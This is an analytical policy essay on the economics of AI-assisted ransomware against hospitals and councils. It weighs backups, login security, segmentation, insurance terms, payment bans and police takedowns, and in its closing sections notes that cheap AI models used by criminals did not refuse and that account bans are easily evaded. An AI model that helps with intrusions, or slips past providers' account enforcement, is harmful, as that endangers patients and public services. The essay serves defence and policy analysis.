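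Until recently there was little evidence that attacks were rising. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted in September that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November experts still had not observed a matching increase in the exploitation of flaws. Later that month the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with victims in several sectors. It gave no number, and the total number of attacks may not have risen, since criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

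The NCSC also expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It calls this "highly likely", which in British intelligence assessments means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. A single attack would fulfil this forecast, which does not cover how many hospitals or councils criminals will attack or whether the attacks will be profitable.

A better test would be the NCSC's yearly count of incidents. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 of these cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. If cheap entry works as the formula suggests, reports should increase faster than nationally significant incidents, because many of the new victims would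 be small.

Officials disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but less than their statements suggest. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more at first because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to act on their own. A hospital with two IT staff can use the defenders' advantage only if someone there has the time and money to do so. After AISI's test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", including those that once seemed too small to be worth attacking.

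## Which investments by a hospital or a city change the attacker's calculation?

A hospital can spend its security budget on keeping criminals out, which lowers s, the chance that an attempt gives them leverage. It can also spend it on preparing to recover without their help, which lowers p, the chance that it pays, and often R, the ransom they keep. When entry was expensive, both deterred criminals about equally. Cheap entry weakens both deterrents, prevention more than recovery.

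### Prevention when attempts cost almost nothing

In the condition for attacking, pR > c_m + c_e/s, prevention deters only through the last term. Halving s doubles that term. For the invented regional hospital, where one attempt in 20 succeeds, the term rises from $100,000 to $200,000 if an attempt costs $5,000, but only from $10,000 to $20,000 if it costs $500. As c_e approaches zero, the term vanishes and the condition becomes:

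pR > c_m

Galinkin expected failed attacks to discourage criminals, since they pay for an attempt whether or not it works. That argument weakens as the price of an attempt falls, because a criminal who loses nothing by failing has no reason to care how often they fail.

The table shows the attacker's expected return on one attempt against the hospital, in thousands of dollars, after different improvements.

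| Change at the hospital | Entry costs 5 | Entry costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +6.5 |
| s halved | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| p halved, to 0.2 | −2 | +2.5 |
| s cut to an eighth | −4.1 | +0.4 |
| p cut to an eighth, 0.05 | −5 | −0.5 |

Halving s used to make an attack on the hospital unprofitable, but with cheap entry the attacker still makes $3,000 per attempt. Halving p no longer deters the attacker either, so modest improvements in recovery are not enough. Larger cuts in s and p have different effects. Cutting p to an eighth, or 5%, reduces the average income from a victim to $20,000, which only covers the cost of the extortion, so the attacker loses whatever they spent on entry. If entry fell to $50, the attacker would still make $825 per attempt against a hospital that had cut s to an eighth, but would lose $50 per attempt against one that had cut p to an eighth.

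Recovery keeps this advantage only if extortion stays expensive. If AI also cut c_m to a fifth, attackers would make $300 per attempt on a hospital that paid 5% of the time.

Prevention is worth buying even if it deters no attackers. If criminals make 1,000 attempts on hospitals like this one and 5% succeed, halving that success rate (s) spares 25 of the 50 hospitals that would otherwise suffer an attack.

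### When prevention still deters

Near-perfect prevention can still make an attack unprofitable. If entry costs the attacker $500, the hospital is unprofitable to attack when fewer than one attempt in 280 succeeds, compared with one in 28 at the original cost. If one attempt in 20 succeeds now, the hospital would have to stop about 13 of every 14 attacks that currently get through.

Prevention also helps if the crew can make only a limited number of attempts, perhaps because AI companies keep banning its accounts. It will try ordinary hospitals, which return $6,500, before one that has halved s and returns $3,000. The better-defended hospital gains mainly because the crew attacks another hospital instead, so total attacks may not fall. If the crew is instead short of negotiators, only better recovery helps, because the crew will choose other hospitals and manufacturers first from the networks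 it has already entered.

A defence can influence the choice of target only if criminals know about it. They can see from outside that a hospital runs an old remote-access server, but not that it tested its backups last month. Announcing that the backups work would prove little, because a hospital with useless backups could say the same. Criminals usually find out whether the backups work after breaking in, and may do a lot of damage before they give up on being paid.

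### Backups that work, and backups that don't

The best evidence on recovery comes from Meurs and colleagues' study of 481 Dutch cases, in which about a quarter of victims paid. For each stage of the bargaining up to payment, they estimated how each feature of the victim and the attack affected the outcome, holding the others constant.

Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay than victims with no backups. The estimate implies that recoverable backups would reduce a victim's chance of paying from 50% to below 1%, or to about 18% at the weak end of the likely range. Partial backups, and backups that the attack had ruined, made no detectable difference to whether victims paid.

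The study could not establish why backups failed. Criminals may have destroyed them, or the backups may have been corrupt, out of date or too slow to restore. Many governments recommend keeping a copy off site, out of the attacker's reach. However, Meurs and colleagues cite an industry study in which off-site backups failed more often than cloud ones, perhaps because they are harder to maintain.

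There was no sign that insurance made victims more likely to pay, possibly because policies often cover lost revenue as well as ransoms, which makes refusing cheaper too. But insured victims got smaller discounts on the ransom. Data theft had no detectable effect on whether victims paid. Hiring an incident-response firm made victims more likely to get a discount but no more likely to pay.

Payment also depends on how the attacker bargains. In the negotiation transcripts from the same study, about 33% of Akira's 61 victims paid, compared with 7% of LockBit's 45, and LockBit's average discount was much smaller. High opening demands followed by discounts led to payment more often than low fixed prices. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to selection, since criminals bargain with the victims they expect to be worth the effort, and the victims who reach a discount were already inclined to settle.

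The Dutch cases end in 2022 and come mostly from organisations with the means to report an attack or hire help. They show only correlations, and prepared organisations may differ from unprepared ones in other ways. An earlier study by Meurs and colleagues also found that recoverable backups explained who paid, but it used many of the same police reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

Sophos' survey *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2024* found that criminals tried to compromise the backups of 95% of the healthcare organisations they attacked, and succeeded in two-thirds of those attempts. Among victims with encrypted data, 63% paid to recover it when their backups were compromised, compared with 27% when the backups survived. The median demand was $4.4 million for victims with compromised backups and $1.3 million for those whose backups survived.

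Multiplying each payment rate by its median demand gives about $2.8 million per victim with compromised backups and $350,000 per victim with intact ones, an eighth as much. If protecting its backups reduced pR for the invented hospital by the same proportion, from $160,000 to about $20,000, the attacker would roughly break even on extortion and lose the cost of entry. This estimate is optimistic because victims often pay something other than the demand, and an intruder who reaches the backups has probably done more damage elsewhere too.

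*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that compared security measures with real incidents, describes data from the response firm Arete and the research firm Cyentia in which victims with backups were no less likely to pay than those without. But victims who were able to recover paid 65% of the time, against 84% for the rest, and paid a smaller share of the original demand. A hospital that buys backup software but never practises a full restoration may therefore have spent its money without changing p.

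### Backups as a shared defence

Criminals cannot see a hospital's backups in advance, so they must judge it by what hospitals usually pay. That average would change if most hospitals improved their backups, but it hardly changes when only one does.

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models one attacker and two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities. Each organisation chooses its level of backup effort, b, which includes contingency planning. The attacker chooses how much effort to spend on each group and what ransom to demand. A victim pays if the ransom is no more than L/b, where L measures the cost of permanently losing its data, so doubling the backup effort halves the largest ransom it would pay.

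Each organisation weighs its own costs and losses, and ignores that its backups make crime a little less profitable for the attackers everyone faces. So they all invest too little. This happens even when managers fully account for future losses, so better-informed managers alone would not solve the problem.

In the paper's numerical example of 100 organisations, attacks are unprofitable when a unit of attack effort costs more than 15, so the organisations don't need to coordinate. Between 10 and 15, they could deter the attacker if they all invested more, but without coordination they don't. Below 10, deterrence is "not a realistic option", although coordinated investment still reduces the losses. AI lowers the cost of entry for attackers, which pushes hospitals towards this last case.

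In the example of the invented hospital, suppose that hospitals with good backups never pay and the others pay 40% of the time. At the original entry cost, the average payment rate would fall to the attacker's break-even level if a quarter of hospitals had good backups. If entry cost $500, about 81% of hospitals would need them.

Laszka and colleagues also found that when one group becomes more willing to pay, the attacker concentrates on it and the other group suffers less. If hospitals improved their backups and towns did not, some attacks would probably move to towns.

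Hospitals often pay to shorten an interruption, a motive that matters for critical services but that the model omits. The model treats the loss from interruption as the same whether the victim pays or refuses, so only lost data gives the victim a reason to pay. A backup that takes three weeks to restore does little to shorten the interruption.

### Logins, updates and unnecessary services

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), a study of Microsoft's business accounts, estimated that about 1% of accounts without multi-factor authentication were compromised, compared with 0.008% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99%.

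Multi-factor authentication protects organisations much less than it protects individual accounts. The insurance broker Marsh compared clients' answers about eleven security measures with their insurance claims, and multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests uneven use as one explanation. A hospital that protects 950 of its 1,000 accounts still has 50 that an AI agent can try at almost no cost to the attacker.

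Sophos found in its 2026 survey that 97% of victims whose attack began with stolen credentials had multi-factor authentication somewhere. Having some is therefore not enough, though the figure doesn't show that it is useless, since most organisations of similar size may now have it. The strongest version is phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, which works only with the genuine site, so criminals can't use a fake page to steal it. About half of those victims used passkeys for some purpose. Even complete coverage would not stop a criminal who persuades the help desk to register a new device.

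Phishing or stolen credentials started 47% of the attacks in that survey. If better logins stopped all of these attacks and criminals did not switch to other methods, s would fall by about half, which leaves the +3.0 in the table.

Installing software updates promptly has more consistent support. The review found that the speed of installation was reliably among the best predictors of security incidents, second only to the amount of technology an organisation exposes to attack. In one insurer's data, organisations running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. Hardening, which means setting up computers securely and keeping them that way, was the most effective measure in Marsh's comparison. It scored 5.58, against 1.44 for multi-factor authentication, according to StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective*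 and the review. Marsh did not adjust for other differences between its clients, so well-run organisations may account for part of the gap.

Until recently, criminals exploited only about 5% of known flaws, so IT teams could save effort by fixing those first. The American government publishes a list of them for this purpose. AI could make more of the other flaws worth exploiting, which would make the list a less reliable guide.

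Basic measures can achieve a lot together. In an Israeli survey that the review describes, the share of firms reporting an attack fell by nearly half, from 80% to 42%, among those that had adopted six easy controls, including strong passwords, current software and two-factor login. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has a similar list. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) compared the scheme with detailed records of real incidents and found it strong against malicious remote access but weak against human error. It recommended adding backups and monitoring.

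### Stopping an intruder from spreading

Dividing a hospital's network keeps an intruder who controls a reception computer from reaching the pharmacy database or the backups. This lowers s, because the intruder gains less leverage, and it lowers p if the backups survive.

There is little direct evidence. Meurs and colleagues found 14 victims who suffered a second successful attack. Seven paid after the second attack, and most of those said the criminals could find and destroy their backups because their network was not segmented. The other seven did not pay, and at least two of them had improved their backups after the first attack, including by keeping copies that nobody could alter. These few cases fit the survey evidence that criminals look for backups in almost every attack.

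Early detection lets staff cut off an intruder before the damage is done. In Sophos' 2026 survey, victims stopped 41% of attacks before encryption. The share was 34% for organisations with 100 to 250 employees and 46% for those with more than 3,000. Criminals encrypted data in 50% of cases where the firewall, which filters traffic entering a network, detected the attack before the ransomware ran, and in 71% of cases where it never did. Sophos sells firewalls and so has an interest in showing that they work, though the benefit it reports is limited.

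An AI agent can take over a network overnight, before a small IT department returns to work, but its traffic is conspicuous, so anyone monitoring the network has a good chance of noticing it.

Few small organisations have anyone watching their networks. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours. Galinkin cites a survey, run with a security body for financial firms, in which organisations spent about 0.2% of revenue on security. At that rate, an average American general hospital would have a security budget of about $456,000 a year, and employing five analysts could use all of it. A 25-bed hospital or a small town would have far less. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a review of 77 papers, concluded that small organisations are badly equipped for attacks and that security initiatives have mostly overlooked them.

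Sharing makes a security team affordable, because ten towns could each pay for half an analyst. The closest thing to evidence that this works is in Marsh's data, where monitoring, which included running a security centre or hiring an outside provider, scored 2.19, the fourth-highest result. That figure does not separate shared teams from private ones. Sharing also adds risk, because a criminal who breaks into the provider may reach every client, as Qilin did in South Korea.

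### Working without computers

Manual fallback procedures let staff prescribe drugs, identify patients and order tests on paper. Hospitals already do this during attacks, but some have practised more than others. These procedures reduce the harm that paying a ransom would avoid, so they lower the most that managers would pay. In the earlier example, managers who counted harm to the public in full would pay up to $2 million. If rehearsed procedures halved both the hospital's loss and the harm to patients, that limit would fall to $1 million. Managers might still pay $400,000, but they would refuse the largest demands.

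No study in the review measured fallback procedures directly. The closest evidence is from IBM, which compared 26 factors with the cost of data breaches and found that planning and testing the response was associated with one of the largest savings. Fallback procedures are worth having even if they don't deter attackers, because they also protect patients whom neither a ransom payment nor a restored backup would help in time. A city can prepare by deciding in advance how it will answer emergency calls and pay its staff during an outage.

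### When criminals only steal

Backups and paper procedures don't protect against a threat to publish patients' records. Even with perfect backups, the invented hospital would still be worth attacking if it paid for silence 15% of the time, as Coveware's clients did in the second quarter of 2026. If the ransom were still $400,000, an attempt would return 0.05 × (0.15 × 400 − 20) − 0.5 = 1.5 thousand dollars on average.

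| Measure | Main effect | Use against data-only extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Lowers s | Yes |
| Rapid patching and hardening | Lowers s | Yes |
| Network division | Lowers s, protects backups | Yes, one break-in reaches fewer records |
| Early detection, shared teams | Lowers s | Only if staff act before the data leaves |
| Recoverable backups | Lowers p and R | No |
| Manual fallback | Lowers R, sometimes p | No |
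| Holding less sensitive data | Lowers R, sometimes p | Yes |

A thief may need only minutes to copy a lawyer's files, which leaves little time to detect the theft. The most direct way to reduce the value of a theft is to leave less to steal. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) recommends storing data in separate parts, so that one theft yields only some of it, and encrypting sensitive records so that a thief may be unable to read them. Neither measure helps much if the thief has the login of someone with access to everything.

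Nobody seems to have measured how much less extortionists earn when a victim holds less data. Among the Dutch victims who paid, ransoms were much larger when data had been stolen, so the effect could be large. An attempt on the hospital with perfect backups would become unprofitable only if R fell below $200,000. Hospitals must keep many records for years, but cities may be able to delete more, such as old personnel files and copies that departments made for a single project. Deleting these files has become more valuable now that an AI agent can read a whole archive and find the most embarrassing document in it.

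A hospital can also decide in advance never to pay criminals to keep stolen data private. The decision costs nothing, and the criminals' promise to delete the data is worth little. But criminals will keep attacking until they believe the hospital won't pay.

### Does AI make defence cheaper too?

AI can help defenders find software flaws. According to Techzine, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found two versions before. Firefox users get the fixes by updating the browser.

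Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic used the same model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by 22 May 2026 and confirmed about 91% as real. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, had received 1,596 reports and completed 97 fixes. In November, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lowered its count of reported flaws because many were duplicates, so the backlog is somewhat smaller than it looked.

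A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program lacks certain flaws. A formal proof covers every permitted input, not just the ones someone tested, but such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

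EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs built on the libraries. They show that these programs will not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of processor and operating system. They don't cover every way a hospital's software might use the code, and they can't stop an employee from giving away a password. If software companies extended the method to their products, though, it could push s close to zero for some routes of attack, which is the case where prevention still deters.

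A small hospital or town would gain from this mainly through its suppliers. Its staff would only have to install the updated program, not understand a proof. Even that can be too much for two IT staff, so the simplest way to benefit is to use services whose provider installs the updates. Insurance data in the review supports this for email. Firms running their own Microsoft email server made claims at a rate of 0.19%, against 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% for Google's. The firms may also differ in other ways, and attackers have stolen data through cloud services too.

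Old and specialised systems gain least from AI that finds flaws. If the maker of a laboratory program has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, nobody will issue a fix, however quickly AI finds the flaw. Attackers don't need the maker, and AI also makes it cheaper for them to find flaws in software that only a few hospitals use. The hospital can either replace the system or separate it from the rest of the network.

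A hospital could also hire someone to run an AI agent against its own network before a criminal does. The UK AI Security Institute's test suggests that the model usage might cost a few hundred dollars. The hospital then has to pay staff to close every route the agent finds, because an attacker needs only one, and closing them sometimes means switching off equipment that patients are using.

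## Can payment bans, insurance rules and police action lower the returns?

A hospital that privately decides never to pay does little to deter criminals, because they judge it by what other hospitals do. Governments and insurers can influence many victims at once. Payment bans lower p, the chance of payment. Ransom caps and seizures lower R, the amount the criminal keeps. Controls on cryptocurrency exchanges lower R or raise c_m, the cost of extortion. Arrests and takedowns add legal risk, written as q × L in the earlier example, the chance of a serious loss times its size.

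Cheap entry makes all of these policies less effective. In the invented regional hospital example, the attacker earns an average of $160,000 (pR) from each victim over whom it has leverage. The table shows how far that income would have to fall, or how large the legal risk would have to be, to make an attack unprofitable.

| Attacker's costs | Necessary fall in pR | Or necessary chance of a $4 million loss per extortion |
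|---|---|---|
| Entry $5,000, extortion $20,000 | 25% | 1% |
| Entry $500, extortion $20,000 | 81% | 3.25% |
| Entry $500, extortion $4,000 | 91% | 3.65% |

A law that prevented one ransom payment in four would once have been enough to protect this hospital, but when attackers can break in cheaply, it would have to prevent four in five.

### Making refusal believable

A victim whose systems are down may lose less by paying than by refusing. Criminals know this, so they have little reason to believe a hospital that promises not to pay. A ban adds a penalty for paying, which can make refusal the better choice even during an attack. If criminals then expect no money, they have no reason to attack. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gives this reasoning in its *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), which sets out its proposals.

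The argument fails if victims pay secretly. The Home Office expects reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse illegal payments but accepts that some victims may look for other routes. *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), its summary of the public consultation, records a worry that companies could pay through entities outside Britain. A criminal already inside the invented hospital's network would expect to profit from continuing if more than 5% of such hospitals pay. If AI cut the cost of extortion to $4,000, more than 1% would be enough. Criminals could also blackmail a victim over the illegal payment.

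A ban could also increase deaths by prolonging outages. Suppose that paying avoids a third of the deaths an attack would otherwise cause, and that 40% of hospitals would pay if allowed. A ban that everyone obeyed would then raise deaths per attack by about 15%, so it would have to prevent more than 13% of attacks to save lives overall. If paying avoids only a tenth of the deaths, the ban would have to prevent more than 4%. The estimate of a tenth may be closer to the truth, since Ireland's health service needed months to recover even though it was given the decryption key for free.

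Several respondents to the consultation wanted exceptions for severe cases, such as attacks on hospitals and schools. Exceptions would help desperate hospitals, but they would also give criminals a reason to make hospitals desperate. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025).

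### Britain's plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, councils and schools, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, and ministers will put it into the National Security Bill (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). It will also cover data-only extortion, and organisations that break it may face fines (Zorz, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026, citing the BBC). A fine on a public hospital would take money from patient care, which may make regulators reluctant to impose one.

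In the consultation, 72% of respondents supported a ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Only 233 people and organisations completed the survey, and they chose to take part, so the results are weak evidence of wider opinion and no evidence of how criminals would respond.

Security experts doubt that criminals will respond to a partial ban on ransom payments. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), the researcher Jamie MacColl says that most cybercriminals are "not discerning" and that probably only a full ban would make them take notice. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) describes a workshop of 38 people, mostly from industry. Zorz reports that some of them thought that the ban would do little to reduce attacks and that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage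 of the world total.

A payment ban in one country would do little to reduce the returns of criminals who attack hospitals regardless of nationality. In the invented hospital example, if British hospitals made up 5% of a crew's targets and a ban stopped them all from paying, the crew's average payment rate would fall from 40% to 38% and its return per attempt from $6,500 to $6,100.

However, criminals can take nationality into account when they have a reason to, as LockBit did with Russian victims. A British hospital or council is easy to recognise, but a private infrastructure company may not be. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will not publish a list of the organisations covered by the ban. The government did not answer when asked why criminals would hold back if they did not know which organisations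 were covered.

The Home Office's assessment treats displacement, the movement of attacks to victims outside the ban, as a low risk because attackers are opportunistic. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the ban will deter them. The ban can steer attackers away from hospitals only if they notice which victims are allowed to pay, and attackers who notice that may move to victims outside the ban.

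A ban might be worthwhile even if it shifts some attacks to other victims. The invented crew with time for 15 extortions chose ten manufacturers and five hospitals. If a ban ruled out hospitals and towns, the crew would replace the five hospitals with five small private clinics, and its income after extortion costs would fall by 30%, from $2.3 million to $1.61 million. The clinics would suffer, but an outage at a clinic usually endangers fewer patients than one at a hospital.

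### North Carolina, Florida and Ohio

Two American states banned ransom payments by public bodies several years ago. North Carolina was the first, and its ban covers the whole public sector, including courts, schools and the state university, according to StateScoop, a news site about state government. The state also forbids officials to communicate with the attackers, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*. A state task force helps victims recover instead. The law addresses attacks that encrypt data, and CPO Magazine notes that it may not cover extortion that relies only on stolen data.

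Florida's ban on ransom payments, which does not cover schools, took effect on 1 July 2022. It applies to state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must report an attack within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida enacts law prohibiting state agencies from paying cyber ransoms*.

There seems to be no published study of whether attacks fell in either state, and a convincing one would be difficult. Comparitech counted about 58 attacks on American governments in the first half of 2026. The two states have about a tenth of the country's population, so they might have around 12 known attacks a year between them. Chance could easily move that number by three or four, enough to hide a fall of a third. The duty to report could also raise the number of known attacks even if the true number fell.

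Ohio's rule is milder than a ban. From 30 September 2025, its local governments may pay a ransom only after approving the payment in a public meeting, according to *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025). Officials must therefore defend the decision to voters, which may discourage them from paying even when insurance would cover the ransom. But a public vote also lets other criminals learn that a town pays.

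Meurs and colleagues regard a ban as a "nuclear option" that could ruin unprepared victims, and prefer a cap or tax on ransoms. A cap lets a victim argue that the law forbids a larger payment. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals with different limits, 60 would pay $150,000. A cap at that level would cut the return per attempt from $6,500 to $3,000, although more hospitals would pay. The return would reach zero only with a cap of $50,000, so a cap can reduce criminals' income and still leave attacks profitable.

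### Does insurance feed ransoms?

Critics argue that insurance encourages extortion by giving victims money to pay. Laszka and colleagues mention a similar worry that kidnap insurance may encourage future kidnappings. The Dutch data described earlier support only part of this criticism, since insurance seemed to raise R but not p.

The effect on p depends on what the policy covers. Suppose that criminals demand $400,000 from a hospital and that paying would avoid $500,000 in losses:

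| Insurance | Cost to the hospital of paying | Cost to the hospital of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $500,000 | Pay |
| Ransom only | $0 | $500,000 | Pay |
| Ransom and losses | $0 | $0 | No difference |
| Losses and half the ransom | $200,000 | $0 | Refuse |

Meurs and colleagues recommend policies like the last one, or policies with higher limits for lost revenue than for ransoms. Under the last one, the insurer would pay $500,000 if this hospital refused to pay the ransom and only $200,000 if the hospital paid it. An insurer has little reason to sell such a policy unless refusals reduce later attacks on its other customers, and most of that benefit would go to organisations it does not insure. A regulator could require every insurer to use these terms.

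Insurers can also make customers harder to extort. Before selling a policy, an insurer typically asks about measures such as multi-factor authentication and backups. If they are missing, it may refuse cover, charge more, or pay less. A customer that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, saying the company had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication.

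Insurers' conditions lower s, the chance that an attacker gains leverage, and those about backups also lower p. Their effect depends on what insurers ask, since a hospital can truthfully report having backups that it has never tried to restore. Requiring proof of a full restoration would probably achieve more, but insurers would still care mainly about the cost of claims, which leaves out most of the harm to patients.

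### The takedown of LockBit

In February 2024 police forces from several countries seized the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, and found stolen data that it had promised to delete. According to Coveware, many lawyers and response firms had advised victims to pay because they assumed LockBit would keep its promises to protect its reputation. They based this on the fact that stolen data rarely became public after a victim paid, but the group could have kept the data without publishing it.

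This discovery reduces p for data theft. It should matter less to a victim who needs a decryption key, since the victim can see whether the key works. Later cases have given victims more reason to doubt that paying gets stolen data deleted. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples and the names of the affected customers.

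The takedown also hurt affiliates. The Home Office notes that many had spent heavily on attacks and earned nothing afterwards. A few weeks later, ALPHV's administrators apparently kept the Change Healthcare ransom that they owed an affiliate. Coveware argues that the collapse of the two groups exposed deceptions that the leaders had hidden even from their affiliates, and divided those affiliates. LockBit survived, but by early 2025 it was earning an average of little more than $3,000 per negotiation chat.

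Whether the takedown produced a lasting shift to small groups and lone operators is less clear. In the third quarter of 2025, a year and a half after the takedown, Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases and lone operators for 6%. By the second quarter of 2026 Akira had fallen to 8% and lone operators had risen to 17%, but lone operators were back at 6% a quarter later. With about a hundred cases a quarter, some of this variation is noise. Affiliates seem to have gathered around new leading groups before the market fragmented, so the takedown is at most one cause of the fragmentation.

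Police action did not stop the growth in attacks either. RUSI's *Ransomware: The Final Frontier* reports that the number of victims on leak sites had doubled since 2022, despite the operations against LockBit and ALPHV. Police pressure can also make hospitals less safe. ALPHV dropped its rule against attacking hospitals after the FBI infiltrated the group.

### Sanctions, seizures and reporting

Sanctions make it illegal to pay particular people or groups. Since 2024 Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals, according to the Cabinet Office. RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* lists the aims as exposing criminals' identities, making it harder for them to turn ransoms into money, and damaging trust in the services they use. A cautious victim may refuse to pay if the attacker could be on the list, which lowers p. But a group can change its name,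 and victims rarely know who is behind it. Enforcement has also been light. Britain opened its first investigation of a suspected breach of its cyber sanctions only in 2026, Martin reports.

Seizing a ransom lowers R after the victim has paid. According to Government Technology, Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid $4.4 million in 2021, and the US Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin it paid. Seizures that large would deter criminals if they were common. Police would have to recover 81% of all ransoms to make attacks on the invented hospital unprofitable at an entry cost of $500.

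A duty to report gives police information but does not directly reduce the criminal's returns. Under Britain's plan, medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. The government had intended to make victims outside the ban notify officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, these victims need to disclose a payment only afterwards, which removes most of the policy's effect on p. The Home Office assessed that reporting alone would not "substantively change the status quo".

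Requiring victims to report attacks can still help, because a victim who must report an attack has less to gain from paying to keep it secret. Reports would also help governments learn whether other policies work. The Home Office, for example, has no reliable baseline for ransom payments, and Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report only about 40% of attacks to the police.

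### Why do fewer victims pay?

The share of Coveware's clients who paid a ransom fell from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. Coveware credits better backups and security, police work, and lawyers who now advise against paying attackers not to publish stolen data. Higher demands and changes in who becomes a client could also have contributed.

The LockBit takedown cannot be the main cause of the fall in the rate, because about three-quarters of the fall happened before it. The rate was already down to 37% in 2023. It fell by an average of 17% a year up to 2023 and 19% a year afterwards, so the pace barely changed, though the takedown may have kept the decline from slowing. Payment bans explain even less, because Britain's is not in force and North Carolina's and Florida's cover too few victims to affect the total.

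Better backups can explain why fewer victims buy decryption keys, but not why only 15% of clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid in the second quarter of 2026. Distrust of the attackers and legal advice explain those cases better. The collapse in CL0P's payment rate during 2023 suggests that victims were growing sceptical before police gained access to LockBit's servers.

The effect of higher ransom demands is harder to separate from other causes. Average payments rose greatly over the same years, and a criminal who asks for more should expect more refusals. In the transcripts that Meurs and colleagues studied, victims who faced larger opening demands were less likely to pay, after allowing for the length of the conversation. To estimate how much higher demands contributed to the long decline in the share of victims who pay, researchers would need to know the demands made to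 victims who refused, the state of their backups and the type of attack. They would need this for every year since 2019, and Coveware's published figures do not combine these data.

The fall in payments should last if victims refuse because they can recover without paying. But if they refuse because demands are too high, criminals can get many of them to pay by asking for less, and AI that reads a victim's accounts would help criminals choose the amount.

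### When one person can do a group's work

AI agents weaken policies that depend on criminals needing each other, because they can let one person work alone. A lone operator has no affiliates to alienate, no colleagues who might leak chats and no well-known brand to sanction. Police could damage LockBit by discrediting it, but an anonymous operator has little reputation to lose. But arresting a lone operator ends the operation, whereas LockBit's administrator went back to work after the takedown.

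Lone operators still have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend. Pressure on exchanges and launderers therefore works against them as well as against groups, and may work better as more criminals compete for the same services. Recoverable backups and credible refusals to pay also work no matter who is attacking. AI may make payment bans more effective, because an agent can check with almost no effort whether a victim is a British council. The same check would also make attackers more likely to switch to private victims.

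AI companies can detect criminals and close their accounts, as Anthropic did in the cases described earlier. Losing an account costs a criminal little if a replacement is easy to get. If a crew loses an account after every ten attempts and spends $500 on a new one, each attempt costs $50 more, and the return from the hospital falls from $6,500 to $6,450. Some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates avoided this expense by using accounts stolen from victims.

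Account bans matter more if they push criminals to weaker models. If an open model succeeded half as often, the return would fall to $3,000. The difference in success rates could be much larger against a well-defended network. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two models released within months of it succeeded. Keeping criminals away from the best models could therefore protect well-defended networks until open models catch up.

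AI companies' enforcement does much less to protect organisations with neglected security. The cheap models that most ARTEX users chose did not refuse, and they are probably already good enough to break into a small hospital with an old remote-access server. For such victims, the companies' records may be more useful, because police can use them to identify an operator and the other organisations they have entered. A criminal who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such records.
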